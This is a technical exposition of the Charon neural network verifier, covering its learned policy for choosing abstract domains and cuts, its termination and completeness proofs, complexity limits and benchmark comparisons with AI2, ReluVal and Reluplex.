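The XOR network from the previous section is small enough that a reader can follow the whole search by hand. Its margin depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, and equals 2s − 1 up to s = 1 and 3 − 2s beyond. On the square [0.3, 0.8]², s runs from 0.6 to 1.6. The margin at the top right corner (0.8, 0.8) is −0.2, so the property that every input in the square belongs to class 1 is false.

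Suppose PGD always starts at the lower left corner of the current box, every proof attempt uses a single zonotope with the minimal-area rule for ReLUs, and every cut goes through the middle of a longest side. In this network, h₂ has a negative weight in the margin, so only the upper line of its parallelogram affects the zonotope's lower bound, and this line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower bound on a box is therefore the smaller of the margins at the lowest and highest values of s.

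| Box (x₁ × x₂) | Attack stops at | Margin there | Zonotope bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.8] × [0.3, 0.8] | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | −0.2 | cut at x₁ = 0.55 |
| [0.3, 0.55] × [0.3, 0.8] | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | proved |
| [0.55, 0.8] × [0.3, 0.8] | (0.55, 0.3) | 0.7 | −0.2 | cut at x₂ = 0.55 |
| [0.55, 0.8] × [0.3, 0.55] | (0.55, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | proved |
| [0.55, 0.8] × [0.55, 0.8] | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.2 | not needed | counterexample |

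On the full square, PGD starts at a corner and cannot leave it. Both slopes are 2 there, so each step lowers both inputs and the projection returns them to the corner. The margin at that point is 0.2, so PGD has not found a counterexample. Because the zonotope lower bound on the margin is −0.2, Charon cannot prove the property either, and it splits the square at x₁ = 0.55.

In the left half, s runs from 0.6 to 1.35, and the margins at those two ends are 0.2 and 0.3. The lower bound is 0.2, which proves the property for this half. In the right half, the lower left corner has s = 0.85. The slopes are still positive there, so the attack gets stuck again, at a margin of 0.7. The lower bound is still −0.2, because the right half contains the corner (0.8, 0.8).

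The second cut, at x₂ = 0.55, divides the right half into a lower and an upper part. In the lower part, s runs from 0.85 to 1.35 and the bound is 0.3, which proves the property there. In the upper part, the attack starts at (0.55, 0.55), where s = 1.1 and the slopes are −2. PGD now raises both inputs and reaches (0.8, 0.8), where the margin is −0.2. Charon returns this point and stops.

The two cuts helped by moving the attack's starting point across the line s = 1, beyond which the margin falls towards the counterexample. They did not tighten the failed bound, since −0.2 was already the true minimum on the full square. Charon did not have to search the other two boxes further, because it had proved the property on them. A random start would probably have made the cuts unnecessary, because 68% of the square lies beyond s = 1 and every start there leads to (0.8, 0.8).

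When the property is true, cuts can only help the proof. Anderson and colleagues describe such a run on the smaller square [0.3, 0.7]². Zonotope analysis fails on the whole square, so Charon cuts it at x₁ = 0.5. Zonotopes then prove the property on the left half but not on the right half, which Charon cuts at x₂ = 0.42. For the lower part, [0.5, 0.7] × [0.3, 0.42], the policy chooses intervals, which are precise enough because h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.12, giving a margin of at least 0.12. Zonotopes prove the property on the upper part.

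This run is best treated as schematic, because neither of the ReLU rules from the previous section reproduces it. The minimal-area rule proves the whole square without splitting it. The join that lets h₂ vary independently fails on the left half too, where its bound is −0.6.

### What the failed attack contributes

When an attack fails, the margin F(x*) at the best point it found, x*, still limits how imprecise a successful proof can be. Suppose an analysis gives a lower bound 0.3 below the true minimum of F. If F(x*) = 0.2, the true minimum is at most 0.2, so the lower bound is at most −0.1 and the proof fails. If F(x*) = 5, the same analysis may well succeed. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect Charon to need a more precise domain as x* comes closer to violating the property.

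The attack's guidance is less reliable when x* is far from the true minimum. In the right half of the XOR square, x* has a margin of 0.7, which suggests that a fairly loose analysis might be enough. But the true minimum is −0.2, so no analysis could prove the property there. A policy that relies on x* chooses a fast domain and moves on to the next cut, which happens to be sensible in this case. If the true minimum were 0.01, the same choice could lead to many unnecessary cuts before the policy tried a domain precise enough for the proof.

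The position of x* can also help place the cut. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units h = ReLU(x − 0.8) and g = ReLU(x + 1), and the margin F = 2h − g + 1.9. On the region [−1, 1], the margin equals 0.1 + |x − 0.8|, so its minimum is 0.1 at x = 0.8, the point where h switches on. A zonotope with the minimal-area rule gives a lower bound of −0.06 on the whole region, so the proof fails.

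Cutting at the centre, x = 0, proves the left half, but the right half has a bound of −0.02 and needs another cut at 0.5. If the attack has found x* = 0.8, a single cut there is enough. The unit h is inactive everywhere to the left of that cut and active everywhere to the right, so the analysis is exact on both sides and gives a bound of 0.1.

In a ReLU network, an isolated minimum inside the region lies where some unit switches between active and inactive, because the margin is affine everywhere else. A cut at the minimum separates the unit's two states if the network has one input, but with many inputs the boundary between the states usually runs at an angle to the sides of the box, so a cut perpendicular to one side separates them only partly.

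In the XOR run, moving the cut towards x* would make the search longer. On the full square, x* is the corner (0.3, 0.3). A cut through that corner would lie on the edge of the box and not divide it. If every cut lay halfway between the centre and x*, the cuts would be at x₁ = 0.425, x₂ = 0.425, x₁ = 0.51875 and x₂ = 0.51875 before the attack started beyond s = 1. The search would take four cuts instead of two.

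No fixed position is best in both examples, and Charon's policy therefore calculates a new one for each box.

### The policy

The policy has two parts, one for the domain and one for the cut. Both have the form

φ(θ · ρ(N, I, K, x*))

The function ρ summarises the current situation as a short list of numbers, called features. The matrix θ holds the learned weights, and multiplying it by the features gives a few weighted sums. The selection function φ converts these sums into a decision. Anderson and colleagues use the same four features for both parts:

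- the distance from the centre of the box to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average side length of the box

At the start of the XOR run, the centre is (0.55, 0.55) and x* is (0.3, 0.3). These points are 0.35 apart. The margin is 0.2 and the average side length is 0.5. The gradient of the margin is (2, 2), which has length 2.83.

The features are more informative together. A distance of 0.35 may place x* in the corner of a small box or near the middle of a large one, and the average side length helps distinguish the two. The gradient measures how fast the margin changes near x*, so combining it with the side length gives a rough estimate of how far the margin might fall elsewhere in the box. This estimate can be poor if many ReLUs switch within the box.

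The part of Charon's policy that chooses the abstract domain produces two numbers. One determines the basic shape (intervals or zonotopes), and the other determines the number of disjuncts, which limits how many shapes the analysis may keep separate. Charon clips each number to a fixed range and rounds it to one of the available options.

The part of the policy that places the cut produces three numbers. The first two determine whether to cut the input along which the region is longest or the input with the largest influence on the score of class K. Influence measures how strongly an input affects the output. Anderson and colleagues take this measure from ReluVal, an earlier verifier that also splits the input region but follows a fixed, hand-written strategy.

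Considering only two candidates keeps the number of weights small. If the policy calculated a separate weighted sum for each of the 784 pixels of a digit image, it would need 3,136 weights for this choice alone. It would also work only for networks with exactly 784 inputs, whereas "the longest side" is defined for any number of inputs.

The third number sets the position of the cut along the chosen input. Charon clips it to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the fraction of the distance from the centre to x*. The cut bisects the box at 0 and passes through x* at 1. If the weights for this number were 0, 2.5, 0 and 0, the sum at the start of the XOR run would be 2.5 · 0.2 = 0.5, and the cut would be halfway from 0.55 to 0.3, at 0.425. If a cut would fall on the edge of the box, Charon moves it slightly inward so that both parts are smaller than the original.

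Charon makes every cut perpendicular to one of the input region's sides. A slanted cut could follow the boundary of a ReLU more closely, but Anderson and colleagues rule it out because intervals and zonotopes may not be able to represent the resulting pieces exactly.

### Learning the weights

Charon uses two weighted sums to choose the domain and three to choose the cut, each over four features, which makes 20 weights. *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023), the dissertation of Charon's lead developer, gives three reasons why setting these weights by hand is very difficult. The number of possible settings is huge, neural networks have no easily interpreted structure, and the best weights depend on the property, the network and the abstract interpreter.

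Charon learns the weights from a set of training problems. For a candidate θ, it tries to solve every problem s in the set and calculates

score(θ) = −Σ cost(s)

where the cost of a problem is the time taken to solve it, or p · t if Charon does not solve it within the time limit t. Anderson and colleagues set t to 700 seconds and p to 2, so each failure costs 1,400 seconds.

The penalty p determines how much speed Charon gives up to solve one more problem. Suppose there are 12 problems. One policy solves 11 of them in 100 seconds each and fails on the last, while another solves all 12 in 200 seconds each. With p = 2, their total times, including the penalty, are 2,500 and 2,400 seconds, so the second policy is better. With p = 1, the first policy's total falls to 1,800 seconds, which makes it the better one. A higher penalty therefore favours precise but slower choices over those that solve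 the easy problems fast.

Gradient methods are poorly suited to maximising this score. A tiny change in θ may change no decisions, or it may switch one box from intervals to zonotopes and make the running time jump. Each evaluation also takes a lot of computation, since it requires a full verification run on every training problem. With 12 problems and a limit of 700 seconds of processor time for each, one evaluation can take up to 8,400 seconds. Charon runs the problems in parallel to shorten the wait.

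Anderson and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising functions that are slow to evaluate and have no useful gradient. It repeatedly fits a statistical model to all the scores measured so far, uses the model to choose the next θ, and measures that θ's score. When time runs out, it returns the best θ it has tried.

The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every possible θ. It treats the unknown scores as random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings have similar scores. Oh, Yang and Yi (2015), in *Learning a Strategy for Adapting a Program Analysis via Bayesian Optimisation*, spell out a standard version. Before any measurement, the mean is zero everywhere, and the covariance between the scores of two settings w and w′ is

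k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖² / 2)

This is 1 when the settings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. After some measurements, the predicted score at w is

k K⁻¹ sᵀ

where s lists the measured scores, k lists the covariances between w and the settings already tried, and K is the matrix of covariances among those settings. The uncertainty is zero at a setting already tried, if the measurements contain no noise, and grows with the distance from such settings.

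The rule for choosing the next setting is expected improvement:

E[max(f(w) − s_max, 0)]

Here f(w) is the score at w, which the model treats as a random variable, and s_max is the best score so far. The formula gives the average amount by which f(w) exceeds s_max, counting any shortfall as zero. A setting can rank high because its predicted score is good, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the score could be very good.

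Oh and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter, for which the optimiser has measured 0.1 at 1, 0.65 at 3 and 0.8 at 5. With the covariance above, the model predicts 0.77 at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.59, giving an expected improvement of 0.22. Far from all three points, the prediction returns to 0 with a standard deviation of 1, giving an expected improvement of 0.12. The optimiser therefore tries 4 next, as in their illustration.

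Charon uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement too, through an existing library called BayesOpt.

### Few weights and little training data

The training problems were 12 robustness properties of one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system also used to test Reluplex. Anderson and colleagues report that this small set was enough to learn a good strategy. They conjecture that the small number of features kept the policy from overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training problems.

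They keep the number of features small for two reasons. Overfitting is more likely with many features and little data, and the Bayesian optimisation software of the time could handle only a few tens of parameters, because the search space grows quickly with each one. A policy with 20 weights stays within that limit, and doubling the number of features would raise the number of weights to 40.

Charon's small policy was trained on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but Anderson and colleagues then tested it on image classifiers with hundreds or thousands. All four features are defined for any number of inputs, but their typical values can change with that number. In a cube-shaped region with n inputs, the Euclidean distance from the centre to a corner is √n/2 times the side length, a factor of 1.1 for five inputs and 14 for 784. If PGD stops in a corner in both cases, the same weights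 can produce quite different decisions. Good results on images would show that the policy is useful there, but they wouldn't show that it has learned the best choices for images.

### The precedent in program analysis

Oh and colleagues had already used Bayesian optimisation to tune abstract interpretation in a tool that checks C programs for buffer overruns (accesses to memory outside an array). Like Charon, the tool had to decide where greater precision was worth the extra time.

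One of these decisions concerns flow sensitivity. A flow-insensitive analysis keeps one range of values for each variable over the whole program, while a flow-sensitive one keeps a separate range at each point in the program. In an example by Oh and colleagues, a program sets x and y to 0 and z to 1, then copies z to x, adds 1 to z, and copies x to y. A flow-insensitive analysis can't prove that y is positive at the end, because its single range for y must include the initial value of 0. Tracking only x and y by program point is enough for the proof.

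The tool scores each variable by a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, such as whether the variable is local to a function, and applies the precise treatment to the highest-scoring variables. In the example, five features and a suitable set of weights give x a score of 0.3, y 0.6 and z 0.1. If the tool may choose two variables, it correctly picks x and y.

The full version described each variable with 45 features. Oh and colleagues randomly split 30 open-source programs into 20 for training and 10 for testing, and repeated this five times. The tool treated 10% of the variables precisely. On the test programs, it proved 69.6% of the properties that the fully flow-sensitive analysis could prove and the flow-insensitive one could not. It took 1.7 times as long as the flow-insensitive analysis, while the fully flow-sensitive one took 17.8 times as long.

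On one training set, Bayesian optimisation found weights that proved 63.5% of these properties within 30 evaluations, while random sampling levelled off at 45.2%. Most of the random settings proved none. After studying one program, the developers had guessed that variables negated in a condition would benefit from precise treatment, but the weights learned from the whole collection strongly indicated the opposite.

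The results also show some overfitting, since the tool proved 84.0% of these properties on the training programs and 69.6% on the test programs. This supports Anderson and colleagues' concern about overfitting, which was one reason they used so few features. Their other reason, the limit on the number of parameters, looks less strict because Oh and colleagues successfully tuned 83 weights at once when they added 38 features for deciding which procedures to analyse separately for each call.

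Choosing features by hand, as Oh and colleagues did, takes knowledge of the analysis. *Automatically generating features for learning program analysis heuristics* (2016) later reduced this work by deriving features from small pieces of program code that show when high precision helps to prove a property. Charon's four features are also hand-picked.

Charon differs from the earlier C analyser mainly in that it makes its choices for every box, rather than once for each program before the main analysis starts. Its cuts can also lie anywhere between the centre and x*, whereas the C analyser selects from a finite set of options.

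Charon can also base each choice on the result of a fast preliminary search. Oh and colleagues compared their tool with an approach that uses a fast preliminary analysis of the program to decide where to be precise. That approach proved 80% of the properties that needed flow sensitivity, but took 5.5 times as long as the flow-insensitive analysis. They suggested adding the preliminary result as a feature for their learned strategy. Charon uses its attack in this way, since three of its four features depend on x*, the attack's result.

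## What has been proved about the combined method

Charon never reports a false property as proved, whichever policy it follows. Anderson and colleagues also prove that it always stops and that it is δ-complete, but only after changing one line of Algorithm 1 and making one assumption about the cuts and another about the abstract domains.

### Soundness

When Charon returns "verified", the boxes it has proved cover the whole region, so every input x in the region lies in one of them. The abstract set for that box contains N(x), and class K has the highest score at every point of the set, so class K has the highest score at x.

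The argument requires a sound abstract interpreter, including sound treatment of rounding errors.

### Why Algorithm 1 can run forever

Algorithm 1 would always stop if PGD always found the global minimum of the margin. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, the rest of Charon would then be unnecessary, because the sign of that minimum shows whether the property holds. Real attacks can keep missing the minimum as the boxes shrink.

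Take a network with one input and the margin

F(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x) = |x − 1/3|

on the region [0, 1]. The margin is zero at x = 1/3, where two classes tie, so this point is a counterexample and the only one. Suppose PGD starts at the left end of each box with step size 0.1, and every cut halves the box. All the points that PGD visits have finite decimal expansions, and 1/3 does not, so PGD never lands on it. No sound analysis can prove the property on a box that contains 1/3. Charon therefore moves from [0, 1] to [0, 1/2], [1/4, 1/2], [1/4, 3/8] and so on without end.

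Anderson and colleagues fix this by accepting any point x* with F(x*) ≤ δ as a refutation. With δ = 0.01, the search in the example ends after six cuts, when PGD reaches x = 21/64, where the margin is about 0.005.

### The two assumptions

The proof of termination measures a set by its diameter D, the largest distance between two of its points.

The splitting assumption is that every cut divides a box into two parts, each with a diameter less than λ times that of the box, for some λ < 1. The same λ must work for every network, box and attack result.

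The abstraction assumption is that each network N has a constant K_N such that the abstract output for a box I has a diameter below K_N · D(I), so small boxes give small output sets. Anderson and colleagues state that the assumption holds for intervals, zonotopes and powersets of them. It holds for intervals because a ReLU never widens an interval, and an affine layer widens a box by at most a factor that depends on the absolute values of its weights. Multiplying these factors over the layers gives a valid K_N.

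### Termination

After k cuts, a box has a diameter below λ^k · D, where D is the diameter of the original region. The abstract output for this box has a diameter below K_N · λ^k · D, which is less than δ/2 as soon as

k > log_λ(δ / (2 · K_N · D))

Charon cannot cut a box at this depth again. If the attack finds a point with a margin of at most δ, the search ends. Otherwise F(x*) > δ, so class K leads every other class by more than δ at x*. The abstract output contains N(x*), and each class's score anywhere in that output differs from its score at x* by less than δ/2. Elsewhere in the output, K's score can therefore be lower by less than δ/2 and a rival's higher by less than δ/2, so K still leads and the analysis proves the property on the box.

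A similar argument shows that, under the same assumptions, Algorithm 1 without δ can run forever only by closing in on a point where the margin is exactly zero, as in the endless search above. A search that never stops must follow a chain of nested boxes that shrink to a single point. If the margin at that point were positive, the analysis would eventually succeed. If it were negative, the boxes would eventually contain only counterexamples, and PGD would return one wherever it stopped. The test with δ removes the zero-margin case and also sets a limit on the depth in advance.

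### δ-completeness and its one-sided error

Charon returns a point only after checking that the point's margin is at most δ, and the earlier calls pass that point on unchanged. Charon always stops, so it either proves the property or returns such a point, which makes it δ-complete.

Charon's possible answers depend on the true minimum margin. If the minimum is zero or less, Charon cannot return "verified", because it is sound. If the minimum is above δ, no point passes the counterexample test, so Charon must return "verified". If the minimum is between 0 and δ, Charon can return either answer, so it may report a robust network as refuted.

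The XOR network has a minimum margin of 0.2 on [0.3, 0.7]². With δ = 0.25, PGD stops at (0.3, 0.3) and Charon returns this point as a violation, although the property is true. On the wider square [0.3, 0.9]², the property is false. If the attack stops at the same corner, Charon returns that point, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the real counterexample at (0.9, 0.9). Running Charon again with a smaller δ would fix both cases.

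Whether δ is small depends on the scale of the network's scores. Dividing all the weights and constants of the last layer by 1,000 changes no classification but divides every margin by 1,000, so a δ that was harmless before could now make Charon refute almost every property.

### What the depth bound means

Suppose Charon always halves the longest side of the box. In n dimensions, the square of the longest side is at least 1/n of the squared diameter, and halving that side removes three quarters of its square. The guaranteed factor is therefore

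λ = √(1 − 3/(4n))

For K_N · D = 100 and δ = 0.01, the depth bound is about 122 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 20,700 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. The bounds are this large partly because they use the same λ for every cut. If the region is a cube, n cuts halve each side once, and using the actual side lengths lowers the bounds to 73 and 11,320.

Running time can grow much faster than depth, because each extra level can double the number of boxes. A search of depth 122 could have up to 2^122 boxes (about 5 × 10^36) at its deepest level. Reducing δ tenfold adds about 28 levels for a network with five inputs and about 4,800 for one with 784 inputs.

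The theorem guarantees that Charon stops, but these worst-case bounds don't usefully predict when, because real searches can end far earlier. For the XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]² with intervals, the layer-by-layer calculation gives K_N ≈ 6.3, and the depth bound for δ = 0.01 is 28. Interval analysis proves every box by depth 7. The bound assumes that boxes are split until the abstract output is smaller than δ/2, but the margin in this region is never below 0.2, so much larger boxes are enough.

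### Is it enough to keep cuts off the boundary?

Anderson and colleagues write that the splitting assumption is easy to enforce by keeping each cut away from the boundary of the box. This makes both parts smaller than the box, but the assumption requires them to be smaller by a fixed factor.

If a rectangle has sides 1 and 0.1, halving the short side multiplies the diameter by 0.9963, and halving it again multiplies the diameter by 0.9991. As the short side is halved repeatedly, the factor tends to 1 and the diameter never falls below 1, so no λ < 1 bounds the factor for all the cuts.

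The termination guarantee can fail as a result. Suppose Charon analyses the XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]² with intervals only and always halves the side along x₁. Then x₂ still ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 in every box, however thin. For a very thin box near x₁ = 0.7, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between about 1 and 1.4, and the interval bound on the margin is about −0.6, so the analysis fails there at every depth. The attack never finds a margin below 0.2 either. With δ = 0.01, the search therefore runs forever, even though the property is true and every cut lies well inside its box.

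Charon could have this problem if its policy kept choosing the same influential input instead of the longest side. A measure of influence that accounts for side length would make this less likely, because each cut would lower the input's rank.

The position of the cuts can also keep a region from shrinking towards a point. If [0, 1] is cut at 1/4, and the remaining right-hand part is then cut at 3/8, 7/16 and so on, that part always contains [1/2, 1].

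The assumption holds under a stricter rule that always cuts the longest side and leaves at least a fixed fraction of its length in each piece. If that fraction is one tenth, the depth bounds in the example above rise from 122 to about 511 and from 20,700 to about 81,700. Applying this rule once every fixed number of cuts, with free choices in between, would also be enough for termination, since no cut increases the diameter. The theorem is correct, but Charon needs a rule of this kind to meet the theorem's conditions.

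### NP-completeness

A faster policy could avoid much of this work on ordinary instances, but probably not on every instance. Katz et al. (2017), who developed Reluplex, argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, confirmed the result but found flaws in both halves of the original proof.

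The original argument that the problem is in NP was to guess an input and run the network on it. This did not show that, when counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. This leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and known results about linear programs limit the number of digits a counterexample needs.

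For hardness, both proofs encode 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations. The original encoding used a small subnetwork to exclude inputs that were not close to 0 or 1, but it let through every value between them. Sälzer and Lange's corrected version needs only one hidden layer. With n inputs between 0 and 1, it computes

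y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ adds xᵢ for each plain variable in clause j and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The sum over the inputs reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is 0 or 1. The sum over the clauses subtracts nothing only if every clause holds. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. If the margin is F = n/2 − y, proving robustness on the box [0, 1]^n means proving that the formula has no solution.

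Allowing an error of δ does not make the problem easier. Suppose that each clause contains three different variables and that the formula has no solution. If each input of the network is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, the rounded values violate some clause. At the original input, this clause subtracts at least 1 minus the rounding distances of its three variables. The sum over the inputs is n/2 minus the total of all the rounding distances, which includes those three, so the margin is at least 1 everywhere. A formula with a solution gives a margin of 0 somewhere. A δ-complete verifier with δ = 0.5 would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3SAT. Unless P = NP, no such verifier finishes in polynomial time on every instance.

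Splitting makes each part easy to verify, but the number of parts can grow exponentially, so this limit remains. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because a verifier can then try every combination of active and inactive states.

### The convex relaxation barrier

NP-completeness limits methods that must always give an answer. Methods that bound the margin once, without splitting, avoid that limit by leaving some instances undecided. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how tight these bounds can be if the method replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region. The smallest such region for an ambiguous ReLU is a triangle, which Planet already used. DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN use looser regions, so their bounds cannot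 be better than those from the triangles. Salman and colleagues prove that a second family of methods, which work with the dual of the optimisation problem, cannot improve on the triangle bounds either.

They then computed the best possible bounds in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. One digit classifier had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained with PGD attacks. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, PGD found errors for 15.9% of the test images. A fast method left 71.3% of the images without a proof, and the optimal triangle relaxation still left 61.6%. So for about 46% of the images, PGD found no error and the optimal relaxation gave no proof. An exact integer-programming solver with a one-hour limit reduced this undecided share to about 18%, so much of the gap came from the relaxation.

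The barrier matters less for networks trained to be easy to verify. For the same architecture trained with a relaxed bound, the optimal relaxation left 17.2% of the images unproved, close to the exact error of 14.5%.

Later relaxations passed this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time, and reports that a fast algorithm based on it outperforms the best possible triangle method. Multi-neuron relaxations can also pass the barrier, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that they are incomplete too, even if they treat every neuron in a layer together as precisely as a convex set allows.

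Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The hidden units can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Every convex set that contains the two reachable points also contains the midpoint, so the best lower bound from a layer-by-layer relaxation is 0. Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem.

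Splitting the region at x₂ = 0 improves the bound considerably because it puts the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) in different halves. On the half with x₂ ≤ 0, the smallest convex set containing the reachable hidden values is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The minimum output over this triangle is 2/3, and by symmetry the other half has the same bound. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0.5 when it treats the region as a whole, but it can after this one split.

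Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations become exact if the verifier divides the input region into suitable convex pieces, and that they need fewer pieces than single-neuron relaxations. Charon needs only bounds whose error is smaller than the margin, not exact ones. Under the abstraction assumption, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the diameter of the box. Even with intervals, the error therefore falls below the margin once the boxes are small enough, although this may require exponentially many boxes.

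## The 2019 experiments against AI2, ReluVal and Reluplex

The termination theorem does not establish how long Charon takes on real networks. Anderson and colleagues measured this on image classifiers and compared Charon with three earlier verifiers: AI2, ReluVal and Reluplex.

### The three rivals

AI2 analyses the whole input region in a single pass, using an abstract domain that the user picks beforehand. It doesn't search for counterexamples or split the region, so it can never show that a property is false. If the pass fails to prove the property, AI2 returns "unknown". Its strength is the range of networks it accepts, which includes convolutional ones. Gehr and colleagues turn a convolutional layer into an affine layer by copying the filter's weights into a large matrix, with one row for each position of the filter. For example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image becomes a matrix with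 9 rows and 16 columns. In one pass with at most two zonotopes, AI2 proved that a convolutional network still recognises a handwritten 8 however an adversary brightens its 84 lightest pixels.

Like Charon, ReluVal splits the input region. Wang, Pei and colleagues built it around bounds that are linear expressions in the inputs, as described in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). In their example, input x lies in [4, 6] and input y in [1, 5]. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals place the hidden units in [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the output falls in [0, 22]. ReluVal subtracts the expressions first, which leaves x + 2y and gives the exact range, [6, 16].

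ReluVal loses this precision at a ReLU whose input can have either sign. It replaces the lower expression with zero and, if the upper expression can also be negative, replaces that with its largest value. In the XOR network on [0.3, 0.7]², this happens to h₂, which ReluVal then treats as any number between 0 and 0.4. The lower bound on the margin is −1.4, the same as with plain intervals.

When the bounds are too loose, ReluVal tests the midpoint of the box as a possible counterexample and then halves one side. To choose the side, it computes a limit on how steeply the output can change along each input, multiplies this by the length of the side, and picks the largest product. In the XOR example, three cuts produce four equal squares. ReluVal proves the property on the two squares where h₂ is always active or always inactive, and needs two more cuts for each of the others, for a total of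 seven. Wang and colleagues prove that enough splitting makes the bounds as tight as needed, and Anderson and colleagues class ReluVal as complete, although the program stops after a preset number of rounds.

Reluplex decides the exact problem. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. Take a network with hidden units a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) and the output a − b, which always equals x. Suppose we ask whether some x in [0, 1] gives an output of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises a to 0.5. Now a no longer equals ReLU(x), so the solver raises x to 0.5 as well. All the constraints now hold, so the answer is yes,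 and the solver hasn't had to consider any ReLU's active and inactive cases separately.

If such repairs are not enough, Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases. Its developers tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. On these networks, Wang and colleagues found that ReluVal was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. ReluVal also took less than 4 hours to prove a property that Reluplex had not settled after 5 days.

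### The instances and the time limit

Anderson and colleagues collected 602 instances on seven networks. Three fully connected networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Their sizes are 3 × 100, 6 × 100 and 9 × 200, where the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number of units in each hidden layer. Three more, of sizes 3 × 100, 6 × 100 and 9 × 100, classify small colour photographs from CIFAR. The seventh network has four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers.

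ReluVal and Reluplex did not support convolutional layers, so the comparison with them used only the 585 instances on fully connected networks. The other 17 instances were on the convolutional network, far fewer than the "around 100" per network that the paper describes. The overall totals therefore depend almost entirely on the fully connected networks.

Every instance is a brightening property, a type that AI2's developers had also used. For a chosen threshold τ, each pixel at least as bright as τ can take any value from its current one up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. The original image is therefore at a corner of the input region instead of its centre. Fixing the darker pixels also leaves far fewer sides to cut, 84 instead of 784 for the handwritten 8 above. The results may not hold for the more common regions in which every pixel can become slightly lighter or darker.

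Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per instance, on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors. Counting processor time instead of elapsed time prevented Charon from gaining an advantage by running on many threads. With all eight processors busy, the limit would run out after about two minutes. The limit is short for an exact solver such as Reluplex, so its results here measure speed and provide little evidence of what it could eventually prove.

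None of the instances involves ACAS Xu, on which Reluplex and ReluVal had obtained their main results. ReluVal had also been tried on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, where it proved robustness for 39.4% of 5,000 images.

Anderson and colleagues could not obtain the original AI2 program, although one of them, Chaudhuri, had helped develop it. They wrote their own version from the published description, using the same abstract interpretation library as Charon. They ran it both with a single zonotope and with up to 64.

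### Results

Charon solved more instances than AI2, ReluVal or Reluplex. The table shows the number Charon solved divided by the number each other tool solved. The column for proofs alone gives a calculated upper limit, explained below.

| Rival | Instances | Charon's total, as a multiple of the rival's | Same multiple for proofs alone, at most | Counterexamples found by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
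| AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | 602 | 1.597 | 1.27 | none possible |
| AI2, one zonotope | 602 | 1.847 | 1.47 | none possible |
| ReluVal | 585 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Reluplex | 585 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1 |

Charon solved 59.7% more instances than AI2 with 64 zonotopes and 84.7% more than AI2 with one zonotope. It also solved every instance that ReluVal solved. Reluplex finished at most 35 of the 585 instances, based on its ratio.

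The two versions of AI2 show the drawback of fixing the domain in advance. The ratios imply that AI2 solved about 16% more instances with 64 zonotopes than with one, but the 64-zonotope version timed out on every instance of the convolutional network. On the instances that both tools solved, Charon was 6.15 times faster than the 64-zonotope version and 1.12 times faster than the single-zonotope version. Anderson and colleagues claim that Charon solved more instances than the 64-zonotope version on "most" networks, so its lead also varied.

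### The share due to counterexamples

Charon found counterexamples for 123 of the 585 instances on fully connected networks, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none. This is strong evidence that a gradient attack was better at refuting these properties than the other two tools' methods. However, Charon counts an input as a counterexample if its margin is at most δ, and Anderson and colleagues do not state their value of δ, so some of the 123 could be inputs that narrowly satisfy the property.

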